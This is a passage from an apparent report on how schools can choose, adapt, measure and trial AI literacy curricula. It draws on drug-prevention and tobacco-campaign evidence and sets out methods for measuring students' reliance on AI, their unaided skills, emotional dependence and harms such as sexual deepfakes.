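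| Starting to drink | Risk 30% higher | Odds 22% lower |
| Heavy drinking in the past month | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Each trial randomized which schools got the program, so each is good evidence about its own version. The confidence intervals are far enough apart that chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. But nobody randomly assigned schools to one version or the other, and the trials differed in their cities, years, students and teachers as well as in the alcohol lesson. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the new content or the new teacher training made the difference, and they recommend testing both curricula in the same trial.

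The length of the training is a poor explanation for why the second version did better. The ministry had cut the European developers' three days to two, and the researchers suspected that this had hurt the first version, but teachers of the second version also got 16 hours. What students learned is a better clue. *Effects on secondary outcomes of the Brazilian version of the European unplugged* (2022) reports that #Tamojunto2.0 increased students' knowledge of drugs and their negative beliefs about alcohol, but had no clear effect on their decision-making or refusal skills. This fits the idea that a plain message against drinking helped. However, students could have heard that message from the restored lesson or from their newly trained teachers, and the pandemic canceled the later survey that might have helped show whether these beliefs explained the delay in drinking.

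The Brazilian result raises doubts about basing AI lessons on harm reduction, but the Australian and British alcohol lessons also used that approach, with students of about the same age, and reduced drinking. Their designers built them around harm reduction and had students rehearse decisions, while the Brazilian ministry took a program designed for something else and replaced a clear message with open questions. That may explain the different results, though nobody has tested it. Until someone does, schools should be careful about dropping a clear "don't" when most students have not yet started. Most teenagers already use AI for schoolwork, so harm reduction is a reasonable approach to that use, but a lesson on sexual fakes should tell students plainly not to make them.

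### What schools can safely change

Some changes to Unplugged did no damage. All three Brazilian versions replaced information about heroin with information about crack cocaine, a bigger problem in Brazil, and one of them delayed drinking. The review *Prevention of Alcohol Consumption Programs for Children and Youth* describes a Nigerian adaptation that reduced recent drinking.

A school can probably change the examples in an AI lesson, such as the chatbot, the school subject or the names in a scenario, without making the lesson much less effective. Changing the message or what students practice makes it a different program that needs its own test. For example, a district that welcomes chatbots might cut the lesson on working without one because it sounds like a ban, while a district that bans them might cut the lesson on using them well. Either district could still cite the original trial,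 even though it tested a different program.

It is easier to tell in hindsight which changes remove something essential. Brazil's ministry kept the theme of every lesson and probably did not think it was removing anything essential. Schools should therefore list every change they make, which could help them find the cause if the results are disappointing. The ministry deserves credit for having its version tested, accepting a bad result and then testing a revised version, which few governments have done with a school program.

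### How much of the program students receive

Researchers use "fidelity" for how closely teaching matches the program as designed, and "dose" for how much of it students get. High fidelity and a large dose can't make up for a flawed program. Brazilian teachers, for example, completed more of the program version that increased drinking than of the version that delayed it.

But even a good program cannot help students who never receive it. In the 2019 trial, every class in the small city of Eusébio finished all 12 lessons, but only half of the classes in São Paulo did. At least 493 of the 2,840 students in program schools, or 17%, got no lessons. Teachers who felt overwhelmed or uncomfortable were free to stop, as they would be in many ordinary schools.

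Sanchez and colleagues also estimated that the full program reduced the odds of starting to drink by about 29%, compared with 22% for everyone in the program schools. They conclude that the effect was greater in classes that received every lesson. But their method assumes that only students who got all 12 lessons benefited, so it would produce a larger estimate for the full program even if four lessons worked as well as 12.

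Counting the lessons taught can also miss what teachers leave out of them. When Brazil first tried Unplugged in 2013, 94% of classes received all 12 lessons, but only 57% followed the manual. Teachers could not fit each lesson's three to five activities into 50 minutes.

The order of the lessons matters too, because classes that run out of time lose whatever comes last. *Effectiveness evaluation of the school-based drug prevention program #Tamojunto2.0* (Sanchez, Valente and colleagues, 2019), the trial's published plan, puts coping, problem solving and goal setting in the last three lessons. Most students whose classes started but did not finish the program got only four lessons. If their teachers followed the order, these students discussed alcohol and peer influence but never reached problem solving, one of the few ingredients that Onrust and colleagues repeatedly linked to better results.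 An AI curriculum that spends its first three lessons explaining how chatbots work has the same weakness. It would be safer to have students practice checking a chatbot's answer in the first lesson and add the explanations later.

### Teachers, training and number of lessons

Regular teachers are the best default choice to teach AI literacy. They have done better than outside professionals in drug education, and police officers taught the redesigned D.A.R.E. program that may have increased drinking. History or biology teachers can also tell when a chatbot's answer in their own subject is wrong.

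Willing teachers are better still. In the 2014 trial, the classes that stopped early did so mainly because the teacher was on medical leave or did not feel comfortable with the program. But a curriculum may do better in a trial with willing teachers than it will after a district makes it compulsory. A district should ask how the trial's teachers were chosen and, if they volunteered, start with its own volunteers.

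Training should have teachers practice the lessons, as it did in the Australian alcohol trial. Role-play and group work were unfamiliar to many of the Brazilian teachers. *Effects on secondary outcomes of the Brazilian version of the European unplugged* notes that those who taught the second version felt insecure discussing drugs with students, despite two days of training and a phone call every two weeks to answer their questions. A day spent learning to write prompts will not prepare a teacher for a student who asks why copying from a chatbot is wrong if nobody gets caught, so teachers need to rehearse that conversation with colleagues.

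Four to 12 AI lessons is a sensible starting point, because single sessions have a poor record, sessions beyond about 12 add little, and a four-class misinformation course in India succeeded. However, no trial has compared different numbers of AI lessons. Before adopting a curriculum, a school should have one teacher try a lesson with a real class and time it.

The evidence for booster lessons in later years is limited. The case for them is stronger in AI literacy than in drug education, because a student who took the course at 12 will be using very different tools at 14. One or two lessons a year, with new examples and the same checking method, would take little class time.

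### What happened when tobacco companies taught prevention

Around 2000, the cigarette maker Philip Morris ran a national advertising campaign for young people called "Think. Don't Smoke". *Getting to the truth* (2002) used two telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds to compare it with "truth", a campaign by the anti-smoking American Legacy Foundation. Those who had seen the "truth" advertisements held stronger anti-tobacco attitudes, while those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements generally did not and were more open to smoking.

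*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (2009) surveyed the same young people more than once. Those who remembered the "truth" advertisements were less likely to start smoking, while those who remembered the Philip Morris ones became more likely to say they would smoke soon. Neither study was a randomized trial, and teenagers already drawn to cigarettes may have paid more attention to a cigarette company's advertisements.

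*Big Surprise* (2023), a fact sheet from the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, summarizes a larger study from 2006. The study used surveys of 103,172 students and adjusted for cigarette prices, smoke-free laws and other anti-smoking advertising on television. The tobacco industry's anti-smoking advertisements aimed at young people made no difference to smoking. Among 10th and 12th graders, greater exposure to its advertisements aimed at parents was associated with stronger approval of smoking and a greater likelihood of having smoked in the past month. The advocacy group opposes the industry, but two federal health institutes and a health charity funded the study.

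An earlier version of the fact sheet from Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids cites a 2008 National Cancer Institute report that called the industry's youth programs "generally ineffective" and said they may have led some young people to start smoking. It also cites a review that blamed the poor results on the companies' failure to include the most powerful arguments against smoking, such as its effects on health. A sponsor's lesson can therefore be accurate and still fail because it omits the point that would most hurt sales.

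### Whether to use AI companies' materials

According to Gecker and Bynum, schools can get training on AI tools from the companies that make them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Google also supplies complete lessons on online safety through Be Internet Awesome, which improved children's knowledge but had no clear effect on their behavior.

Schools have good reasons to accept such help. AI companies know their products and can update materials as soon as a product changes. Thorough training is expensive, and a poor district that refuses free training may end up with none. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because no teenager should smoke, but most schools want students to learn to use AI for some things. AI companies also have a reason to teach students to catch wrong answers, since customers who rely on them may blame the product.

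The company and the school have different interests in how much students use AI. A student who writes an essay unaided, or takes a personal problem to a friend, uses the product less. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Gecker and Bynum that good AI literacy "includes knowing when not to use it". A training session on a company's own tools can easily leave that out, even if no one intends to mislead. Students may also take the company's name on a lesson as a sign that the school considers the product safe.

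No trial appears to have compared AI lessons from companies with independent ones, so the tobacco studies are a reason for caution but not proof that company lessons will fail. Schools could reasonably use company materials to teach privacy settings and features, and independent materials to cover copied homework, emotional dependence and deciding whether to use AI at all. Utah does something similar, teaching bias, errors, ethics and privacy before offering training on specific tools.

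Schools can also look for money from sources other than AI companies. In Utah, a $500,000 grant from a local healthcare provider paid for a team of eight to give more than 150 training sessions around the state. If a district does take an AI company's money, it should insist on the right to change the lessons and should not require students to open accounts with that company.

### Why lessons built on AI errors go out of date

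Teachers at the Charleston training day gasped and laughed at the garbled world map. But obvious mistakes are also easy for developers to notice, and a teacher may lose credibility with the class if the AI no longer makes the mistake the lesson describes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) shows how quickly AI models can stop failing questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google built the 544-question test from questions that at least one AI model had already gotten wrong. By November 2026, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. People working alone with pen and paper got 91% of the 136 original questions right, usually in about a minute. A teacher who used these questions to show that AI fails at easy tasks might find that the students made more mistakes than the chatbot.

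These errors still occur, but they have become harder to produce on demand. When the same five models had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average score fell to 86%. Almost three quarters of their wrong answers involved visual perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses. Questions about pictures are therefore the most likely to produce a striking error for now, but that may change by next year.

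One wrong answer is also weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on several wordings of the same questions. On a set of school math problems, the typical model correctly answered at least one other wording of 64% of the problems it had first missed. It also failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had first gotten right. A class that watches a chatbot fail once may conclude that AI can't do math, when rewording the question might have produced the right answer.

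### What to teach instead

The rewording results suggest an exercise that should stay useful after any particular chatbot error is fixed. Groups of students ask a chatbot the same question in five wordings and compare the answers. If the answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and the students look for an outside source to find out which. If the answers all match, the students still check them, because a chatbot can repeat the same mistake. The exercise works in both cases, so the teacher does not have to predict whether the answers will match.

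Older students could also measure how often a chatbot is wrong. Suppose a class tests one on the subject the students are studying and finds that 97% of the answers are right. If the errors are independent, a student who asks 20 questions has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.97²⁰). Next year's class can repeat the test and redo the calculation with its own result. The lesson will still be accurate if the chatbot has improved, and students can discuss which answers are still worth checking.

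Some topics hardly depend on AI making errors. A student who needs to be able to write an argument in an exam has a reason to practice without AI, however good it becomes. Better image generators do not reduce the harm that a fake sexual image does to a classmate. Lessons on these topics will need new examples, but their message can stay the same.

Visible errors are still useful for getting a class's attention. A curriculum can list them on a separate page, with the tool and date for each, so that a teacher can replace an example without rewriting the lesson. The teacher should try each example on the morning of the lesson. If the chatbot now gets it right, the teacher can show last year's wrong answer next to today's and ask students how they would have known which to believe. Nobody has tested these exercises in a trial, but they fit what has worked in media literacy and don't require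 the chatbot to make a mistake during the lesson.

### Warning signs

A school should look harder at an AI literacy curriculum if any of these is true:

- The supplier's evidence comes from a version with a different message, different practice or better-trained teachers.
- Students do not practice anything until the last few lessons.
- The activities do not fit into a normal class period.
- Teachers must give the lessons but have never rehearsed one.
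- Nobody plans to record which lessons each class receives.
- A company that sells AI wrote or paid for the lessons, and they never suggest doing without it.
- A lesson falls apart if the chatbot gives the right answer.

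## Measuring reliance and harmful use

Puppart and Aru found that the Estonian students who read a four-minute text about ChatGPT rated themselves better informed about using it wisely than the comparison group did (3.42 against 2.77 on a four-point scale, *d* = 0.76), but made no better decisions about its answers. An evaluator who used only the questionnaire would have reported a success. Schools can avoid this mistake by recording what students do with AI. It is fairly easy to record whether students accept wrong answers, harder to record whether they have AI do their schoolwork, and very hard to record harmful use.

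### Self-ratings, satisfaction and quizzes

People's ratings of their own AI literacy are a poor guide to their test scores. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 288 Taiwanese teachers to rate their own skills and answer 25 multiple-choice questions. The correlations between self-rated and tested skills ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

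Of the 186 teachers who had studied AI literacy, 75 belonged to a group that rated itself slightly above average but scored average or below. No such group appeared among the 102 who had not studied it. AI literacy courses may have raised teachers' confidence more than their knowledge, or confident teachers may have been more likely to take them.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies of German-speaking adults and found an average correlation of 0.055 between self-ratings and test scores (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). If both scores follow a bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating would have the higher test score only about 52% of the time. The estimate is shaky because all three studies come from one research program, and the largest reported a correlation and a *p*-value that don't match. But in two of the studies,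 people's scores on one AI test correlated at almost 0.6 with their scores on another, so the tests were measuring something in common that the self-ratings mostly missed.

Self-ratings can also miss a real improvement. After the French workshop, pupils asked a chatbot many more follow-up questions, but Clerc and colleagues found no clear change in any single part of their questionnaire. Questions about specific habits may work better than questions about general ability. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire on checking and reflecting on AI output. Its scores predicted how accurately people judged claims in a fact-checking task.

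Students can be satisfied with a chatbot even when they rely on it too much. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, 50 undergraduates solved 14 programming problems with a chatbot that gave correct suggestions for eight and flawed ones for six. Students who followed more of the flawed suggestions were more satisfied with the chatbot afterward (*r* = 0.35) and trusted it more (*r* = 0.44). Students who don't notice that they have been misled have no reason to complain. Self-rated AI literacy did not predict who followed the flawed suggestions. The sample is small, and the students were rating a chatbot rather than a lesson.

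A quiz is better than a self-rating because students can get the answers wrong, but its scores can understate or overstate a course's effect. The misinformation course in India improved students' judgment but not their grasp of its concepts, while many drug lessons improved knowledge without changing behavior.

### Whether AI knowledge makes people overconfident

*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reported a broader conclusion than the original paper supports: that people with more technical understanding of AI were worse at judging their own AI-assisted performance. If true, this would be a problem for anyone teaching AI literacy.

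*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested 246 Americans on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem. On average they solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. People in an earlier study who worked without AI averaged 9.5, and ChatGPT working alone averaged 13.7.

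People who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their logic test scores by more, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Self-rated critical and practical AI skills had no significant link with overestimation. Someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may also overrate their test score, so the result is another reason to distrust self-ratings, but it doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident.

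The overestimation itself is better established. Fernandes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 452 people and offered a bonus for accurate estimates, but those using AI still overestimated their scores. But in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants underestimated their scores on a six-question final test by an average of 0.93 points if they had worked without AI and 0.53 if they had used it. The underestimates did not differ significantly among the study's five groups. A school therefore can't correct students' estimates by subtracting a fixed amount.

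### Testing which answers students accept

The most direct test of reliance is to show students a mix of right and wrong AI answers and record which ones they accept. It produces two numbers:

- *H* is the share of correct answers that students accept. Underreliance lowers it.
- *F* is the share of wrong answers that students accept. Overreliance raises it.

An evaluator needs both. If only *F* counted, a student who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

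Discernment is the gap between the two, measured on a bell curve:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A *d′* of 0 means that students accept right and wrong answers equally often, and a higher *d′* means that they are better at telling them apart. *d′* is not the effect size *d*. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same measure for judging how well people check AI-assisted work. It uses *H* for the share of errors caught, but the value of *d′* is the same.

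Two students can have the same discernment but differ in caution. Suppose Ana accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, while Ben accepts 50% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. Both have a *d′* of about 1. Which of them makes better decisions depends on *p*, the share of the AI's answers that are right:

Share of sound decisions = *p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*)

If the AI is right half the time, Ana and Ben each make sound decisions 67% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time, Ana's figure rises to 82%, while Ben's falls to 52% because he rejects so many good answers.

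#### A worked example

In Puppart and Aru's experiment, half of ChatGPT's solutions were wrong. The averages show how a lesson can lead students to accept fewer wrong answers and still leave them worse off.

| | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (*H*) | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Wrong answers accepted (*F*) | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Discernment (*d′*) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Sound decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | 63% | 57% |
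| Sound decisions if the AI is right 95% of the time | 79% | 63% |

For example, the 79% is 0.95 × 0.81 + 0.05 × 0.44. The lesson group did slightly better when the AI was wrong and much worse when it was right, and the AI's right answers count for more of the total as it becomes more reliable.

With only 36 students, this illustrates the method but is not evidence that such lessons do harm. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in *d′* runs from a fall of about 1.0 to a rise of about 0.3. Some students may also have rejected answers only because they wanted to work out the puzzle themselves. The 95% row assumes that students would accept the same shares of right and wrong answers from a chatbot that was usually right, but they would probably trust it more.

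The share of sound decisions is also an imperfect measure, because a student who accepted every answer without reading it would score 95% in the last row, well ahead of both groups. A school should therefore also report *H*, *F* and *d′*, and consider how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Peh and colleagues give a formula for weighing the harm of accepting a wrong answer against the harm of rejecting a right one. If the AI is right 95% of the time and both mistakes are equally bad, a student should reject an answer only when its warning signs are at least 19 times as common in wrong answers as in right ones (0.95 / 0.05). If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it might be with advice about medicine, the threshold drops to 1.9. Students should be more suspicious when more is at stake, and a good test would include both low-stakes and high-stakes questions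 to see whether they are.

#### Building the test

A teacher can no longer count on a chatbot to supply the wrong answers on request. When Peh and colleagues told a current model to state a falsehood about the material it had been given, it refused all five times. They now use software to insert errors after the model replies. A teacher could insert errors by hand or save real ones as they come up.

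Some of the test's correct answers should be surprising, so that students can't succeed by rejecting whatever sounds odd. Students who reject an answer at first should be able to reconsider it after working through the problem, which Puppart and Aru's experiment did not allow. Recording both the first reaction and the final decision would show whether checking helped. Afterward, the teacher must tell students which answers were wrong, or the test will have taught them false information.

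Short tests produce crude scores. If a test has only four right and four wrong answers, many students will accept all or none of one kind, which makes *d′* infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total for each kind. A student who accepts all four right answers and one of the four wrong ones then has *H* = 4.5 / 5 = 0.9, *F* = 1.5 / 5 = 0.3 and *d′* = 1.8. A perfect score would be only about 2.6, so the test could not separate good students from excellent ones. Several short sets spread over a term would give a better estimate than one long sitting, and would make it less obvious to students that they are being tested.

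### Work without AI, weeks later

To measure how much students rely on AI for schoolwork, a school should test what they can do without it. Grades on work done with AI can rise even when students learn less. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarizes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which 994 students practiced with or without AI tutors. Students with a plain GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than the comparison group during practice, but 17% worse on later tests taken without it.

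Before the course begins, the school should decide what students should be able to do without AI, such as plan an argument or solve an equation, and test whether they can. It should repeat the test with new questions several weeks after the course, in class and with no devices. A surprise test would show what students normally retain, while an announced one would also show whether they can catch up by studying. Scores on either kind may not reflect a change in AI use, because they also depend on teaching, attendance and effort. The comparison group must therefore take the same test under the same conditions.

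Peh and colleagues suggest a faster check. After submitting a piece of work, the student answers a few short questions, without the AI, about what the work says or does. For an essay on a famine, the student might have to explain why the second paragraph attributes the famine to grain prices. The method has a precedent in programming courses. In one study, about a third of students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code passed every test.

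These questions show whether students understand the work, not who wrote it. A student could copy an essay, study it and answer well. Peh and colleagues also warn that the method may favor fluent readers and writers, so a school should let students answer aloud if writing is hard for them. Even so, asking these questions is a better use of a teacher's time than trying to work out who wrote each sentence, which Peh and colleagues say nobody can do reliably.

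### Usage logs and their privacy costs

People are bad at predicting how much they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that they would use it on 20% of easy tasks, but the actual rate was 38%. For five of the tasks, almost nobody predicted using AI, yet between 21% and 54% of the people who did them used it. Students recalling whether they used AI on last month's homework may be more accurate than people predicting their future use, but they also have more reason to hide the truth.

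Logs of students' conversations with a chatbot avoid this problem. They can show whether a student pasted in the question, asked for a hint or requested feedback on a draft, and whether this changed after a lesson. According to Dolan, the chat logs that Fernandes and colleagues collected showed that many people pasted in the problem and accepted the result. But a log can't show whether a student then studied a full solution line by line or handed it in unread.

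Logs also miss any use outside the school's account. If a lesson makes students worry about getting caught, they may move their copying to a phone, and the log will show less copying even if the total hasn't changed. A survey or unaided test should therefore accompany any log.

Reading students' chats is a serious intrusion on their privacy because many students also ask chatbots about their health and personal problems. A teacher looking for copied essays could read about a student's pregnancy scare. Students who learn that adults read their chats may also stop asking for help they need.

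A school can learn most of what it needs from much less data. It could log only a homework tool, have software sort each request into a few categories, then delete the text and keep the weekly totals. Researchers should check the sorting on a small sample from students who have agreed to it and have their parents' permission. Before logging begins, the school should promise not to use the data for discipline and decide how to respond if a message suggests that a student is in danger. A simpler option is to record one supervised assignment, as Clerc and colleagues did with their science problems. Students may behave differently because they know someone will look, but the recording contains nothing from their private lives.

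### Emotional dependence

Hours of use are a poor measure of emotional dependence, since a student may spend those hours studying chemistry. Verí describes a questionnaire designed to measure it, the Generative AI Dependency Scale. Goh and colleagues developed the scale in six studies with 1,333 participants. Its questions cover preoccupation with AI, negative consequences and withdrawal. People who took it twice got similar scores (a reliability of 0.87, where 1 is perfect), and those with higher scores tended to have lower task performance and weaker critical thinking.

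Consistent answers may still be false. The scale also measures dependence on generative AI in general, so a high score might come from a student who can't start an essay without a chatbot or from one who has stopped confiding in friends. A school would need to add questions about companionship and check that younger students understand every question.

A lesson can also change students' answers without changing their behavior. Students who have just learned the signs of dependence may recognize them in themselves and report more, or may realize which answers look bad and report fewer. This is less likely with a question about a particular event, such as "The last time you were upset, who did you tell first?", than with "Do you rely on AI too much?" An evaluator could also ask about loneliness, sleep and time spent with friends. If students report less dependence but are just as lonely and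 see their friends no more often, the lesson may have changed only what they are willing to say.

Serious dependence is probably uncommon, so a trial needs many students to detect a change. In Common Sense Media's survey, 5% of children would take a personal problem to a chatbot before any person. A trial would need about 1,500 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 3%, and more if it assigned whole classes. A smaller trial could concentrate on lonely students, for whom the figure was 14%, but it would have to recruit them without labeling them in front of their classmates.

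### Harm to other people

Sexual fakes of classmates are rarer still. If 1% of students make one in a year and a lesson halves that, a trial would need about 4,700 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At the same 1% rate, a school of 1,000 would average ten such students a year, without any lesson. Chance alone would bring the number down to five or fewer in about one year in 15, so a drop in the year after an assembly is weak evidence that the assembly worked.

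False survey answers can also hide part of a lesson's effect. If 1% of students have made a sexual fake and admit it, and another 1% say they have as a joke, a lesson that halved the real number would reduce the reported number by only a quarter. The effect would look even smaller if some students also hid what they did. A survey should include one or two absurd questions to identify students who are joking. It must also be anonymous, because a truthful answer may be a confession to a crime. Researchers can still match answers from before and after the lesson if students label both surveys with a code that only they know.

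Lessons can also change what students count as harm, as may have happened with Google's online-safety lessons. Questions should therefore describe the act, such as "used an app to make a classmate look undressed", and avoid words like "deepfake" or "abuse" that the lesson may redefine. Even this question could give some students the idea, so a school should ask it only in age groups where the problem is already known, and should not name any app.

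Asking students whether they have seen or received such an image gives an evaluator more data, because one image can reach a whole year group. The answers can't be used to count the images, since 50 students may be describing the same one. Questions for victims measure the harm more directly, but they can cause distress and may miss students who don't know that an image of them exists. Anyone running the survey must offer help to students who need it.

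Official reports are the easiest measure to count but also the easiest to misread, because teaching students how to report an image can increase reports. A rise from two reports to six may therefore be a success. The school can check this against the anonymous survey. If reports rise while fewer students say they have seen an image, the lesson is probably working.

A trial too small to measure the harm can still measure skills. Students could act out what they would do when a friend shares a fake image, and evaluators who don't know which students took the lesson could score them. This tests whether students know how to respond, but only a larger trial could show whether fewer of them make fake images.

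### Existing tests, including PISA

Most published AI literacy measures are unsuitable as the main outcome of a school trial. Verí cites a 2024 review that found 16 scales, 13 of them based on self-report. Researchers have since developed more objective tests, including the 20-question GLAT for university students and a 12-question test for adults. For schools, the closest fit may be a set of 25 multiple-choice questions that Chiu and colleagues tried with 2,390 students in grades 7 to 9. All of these tests mainly cover knowledge, and none measures whether students accept wrong AI answers in their own work.

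GLAT scores predicted performance on AI-supported tasks better than self-rated skill did, which is some evidence that they matter in practice. But a general test can miss what a particular course taught, as one appeared to do in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), which studied a training course for AI users. A test built around realistic scenarios sometimes better predicted how participants did on practical tasks, though the general test better predicted how well they explained their choices. Question format also mattered in secondary classrooms, where Xiao and colleagues found that true-or-false and open-ended questions measured students' prompting skills better than multiple-choice questions did.

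Some questions measure vocabulary more than judgment. One of Zhang and colleagues' questions is which classroom task suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. A student who doesn't know the word could still be very good at spotting false claims. Before choosing a test, a school should read the questions and consider whether a student could answer them all correctly and still copy every essay.

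A test that lets students use a live chatbot has a different problem, because the chatbot may pass it for them. Peh and colleagues use the term "AI floor" for the success rate of someone who just hands in the AI's work. If the AI passes a question half the time, a test needs three times as many such questions to be as precise as one whose questions the AI always fails. In about 700 simulated runs, a current model handled many traditional sources of difficulty without human help, including conflicting figures and long calculations. Teachers should try each question on a chatbot several times, and again whenever the model changes. Five failures in a row show only that the AI probably passes less than 45% of the time. Peh and colleagues are developing a commercial test, and nearly all their evidence comes from simulations, but any teacher with a chatbot can check whether it passes their own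 questions.

PISA's 2029 assessment may become the best-known test of AI literacy. It will simulate social media as well as a browser and chat tool, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*. Watching what students do in a simulation is clearly better than asking how skilled they feel. The international sample will be far larger than that of any trial of AI lessons so far.

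If a simulation gives every student the same scripted replies, countries can be compared fairly. PISA's 2015 teamwork test did this with scripted computer partners. But Peh and colleagues argue that scripting an AI removes the behavior that people must learn to handle, including its errors. A script written for 2029 may also seem dated to students who use newer chatbots every day.

A good PISA score will show that students can judge information when they know they are being tested, but not what they do at home with an essay due, whether they depend on a chatbot for company, or whether they have made a deepfake of a classmate. The assessment also comes too late for a school choosing a curriculum now. The school can still take task ideas from the published draft, as long as it adds its own measures of behavior.

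### Measures for each behavior

No single measure is enough for any of the four behaviors, so where possible a school should pair measures with different flaws, such as a log and an unaided test.

| Behavior | Measure | Known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers, or rejecting right ones | *H*, *F* and *d′* on a mix of right and wrong answers | Students know they are judging answers and may be more careful than usual |
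| Handing over schoolwork | A test without AI several weeks later | Scores also depend on teaching, attendance and effort |
| Handing over schoolwork | Short questions about submitted work, with AI switched off | Students can study copied work, and fluent students have an advantage |
| Handing over schoolwork | Logs of what students ask a chatbot to do | Logs miss other accounts and devices, and can expose private conversations |
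| Depending emotionally on chatbots | A dependency questionnaire, plus whom students last turned to when upset | Lessons can change what students notice or admit |
| Making sexual fakes of classmates | Anonymous surveys of makers, victims and witnesses, compared with official reports | Cases are too rare for one school to detect a change, and false or hidden answers distort the count |

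## Testing a curriculum in schools

Most trials of AI literacy lessons so far have been too small to show whether the lessons work. A trial that could show this needs dozens of classes, a main outcome chosen in advance and a follow-up months later. Few schools can arrange that alone, but several districts could run a trial together by using the same lessons and the same test. For example, they could test a six-lesson course on checking a chatbot's answers.

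### The steps of the trial

The districts should start with a pilot in two or three classes. It will show whether an activity takes longer than planned or whether the test is so easy that nearly everyone gets full marks. A pilot is too small to show whether the course works. In the Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, Rebecca Wolf, who evaluates education programs, suspects that developers relabel failed trials as pilots and file them away. To prevent this, the districts should say beforehand which study is the pilot.

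Next, the researchers publish their plan in a public registry before they collect any data for the main trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials of AI tools, recommends choosing one main outcome. Researchers who change it after seeing the data should report both the original and the revised analysis. In a curriculum trial, the main outcome could be students' discernment four months after the last lesson. The plan should also state the smallest improvement worth having and list the harms the researchers will look for in both groups.

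All students then take a first test, and a computer randomly assigns classes or schools to the course. Moratti, in *How to choose the right level of randomisation in trials*, explains that assigning smaller units gives more precise results but makes it easier for the comparison group to pick up what the others learn. A history teacher with two classes may find it hard to teach only one of them to check a chatbot's sources. In that case, the researchers should assign whole schools, or at least teachers.

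The comparison classes should take a different course of the same length, as the Indian students who studied conversational English did. Otherwise the new course may do better just because it brings a change of routine and extra attention. If a trial finds no difference between the new course and usual practice, that could mean both worked equally well, as the Education Endowment Foundation, a British funder of school trials, points out in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* The districts should compare the course with unrelated lessons to learn whether it works at all, and with their existing AI lessons to decide whether it should replace them.

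The researchers should analyze every student in the group the computer assigned them to, including those who missed lessons. Researchers call this "intention to treat", and the Youth Endowment Fund's *YEF Analysis Guidance* (2026) requires it for both main and secondary outcomes. The results then reflect what a district is paying for, since some students will always be absent. Another reason, given in the Education Endowment Foundation's *Evaluation glossary*, is that students who drop out probably differ from those who stay.

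A school trial only works if the researchers also test the students who were absent. In the French workshop study, Clerc and colleagues left out the pupils who missed the test and another 19 who did not finish all six exercises. Such exclusions can leave out slow or discouraged pupils, whom a school would especially want to know about. A school trial should schedule a second and third testing day.

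### When to stop early

The districts should also decide in advance when to stop the course because of harm. One reasonable rule is to check, once half the classes have finished, whether students who took the course reject more right answers, hide AI use from teachers more, or confide less in other people. If the course group is worse on any of these, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time, the remaining classes wait while someone independent of the developer reviews the data. With three separate checks, a harmless course would have about a 14% chance of triggering a pause (1 − 0.95³). That chance is acceptable for a pause but too high for a claim that the course does harm.

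Some incidents are serious enough that a school should stop a lesson without waiting for statistical evidence. For example, if a student makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate with a tool demonstrated in the lesson, the school should stop using that demonstration the same day.

An early evaluation can't detect a harm that takes years to appear. Students began Take Charge of Your Life in seventh grade, and the evidence of extra drinking and smoking came from eleventh grade. Other schools should therefore wait for the final follow-up before adopting a course, however good the early results look.

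### Why 25 classmates count as about seven students

Students in one class share a teacher, a timetable and a group chat. If the teacher is strict about copying, or one student shows the others how to get a chatbot to write a whole essay, many of their scores will rise or fall together. Testing 25 students from one class therefore gives less information than testing 25 students from different classes.

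The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, measures how alike classmates are. It is the share of all the variation in scores that lies between classes and not within them. Parker, Nunns and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials*, give the standard formula for how many more students a trial needs when it assigns whole classes of *m* students:

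Multiplier = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

With 25 students in a class and an ICC of 0.10, the multiplier is 1 + 24 × 0.10 = 3.4, so a class of 25 provides as much information as about seven unrelated students. Testing more students in each class adds little, since even a class of 100 would count as only about nine. The 500 students in the trial planned by Chen and colleagues come from four classes, and would count as roughly 40 if the researchers assigned whole classes.

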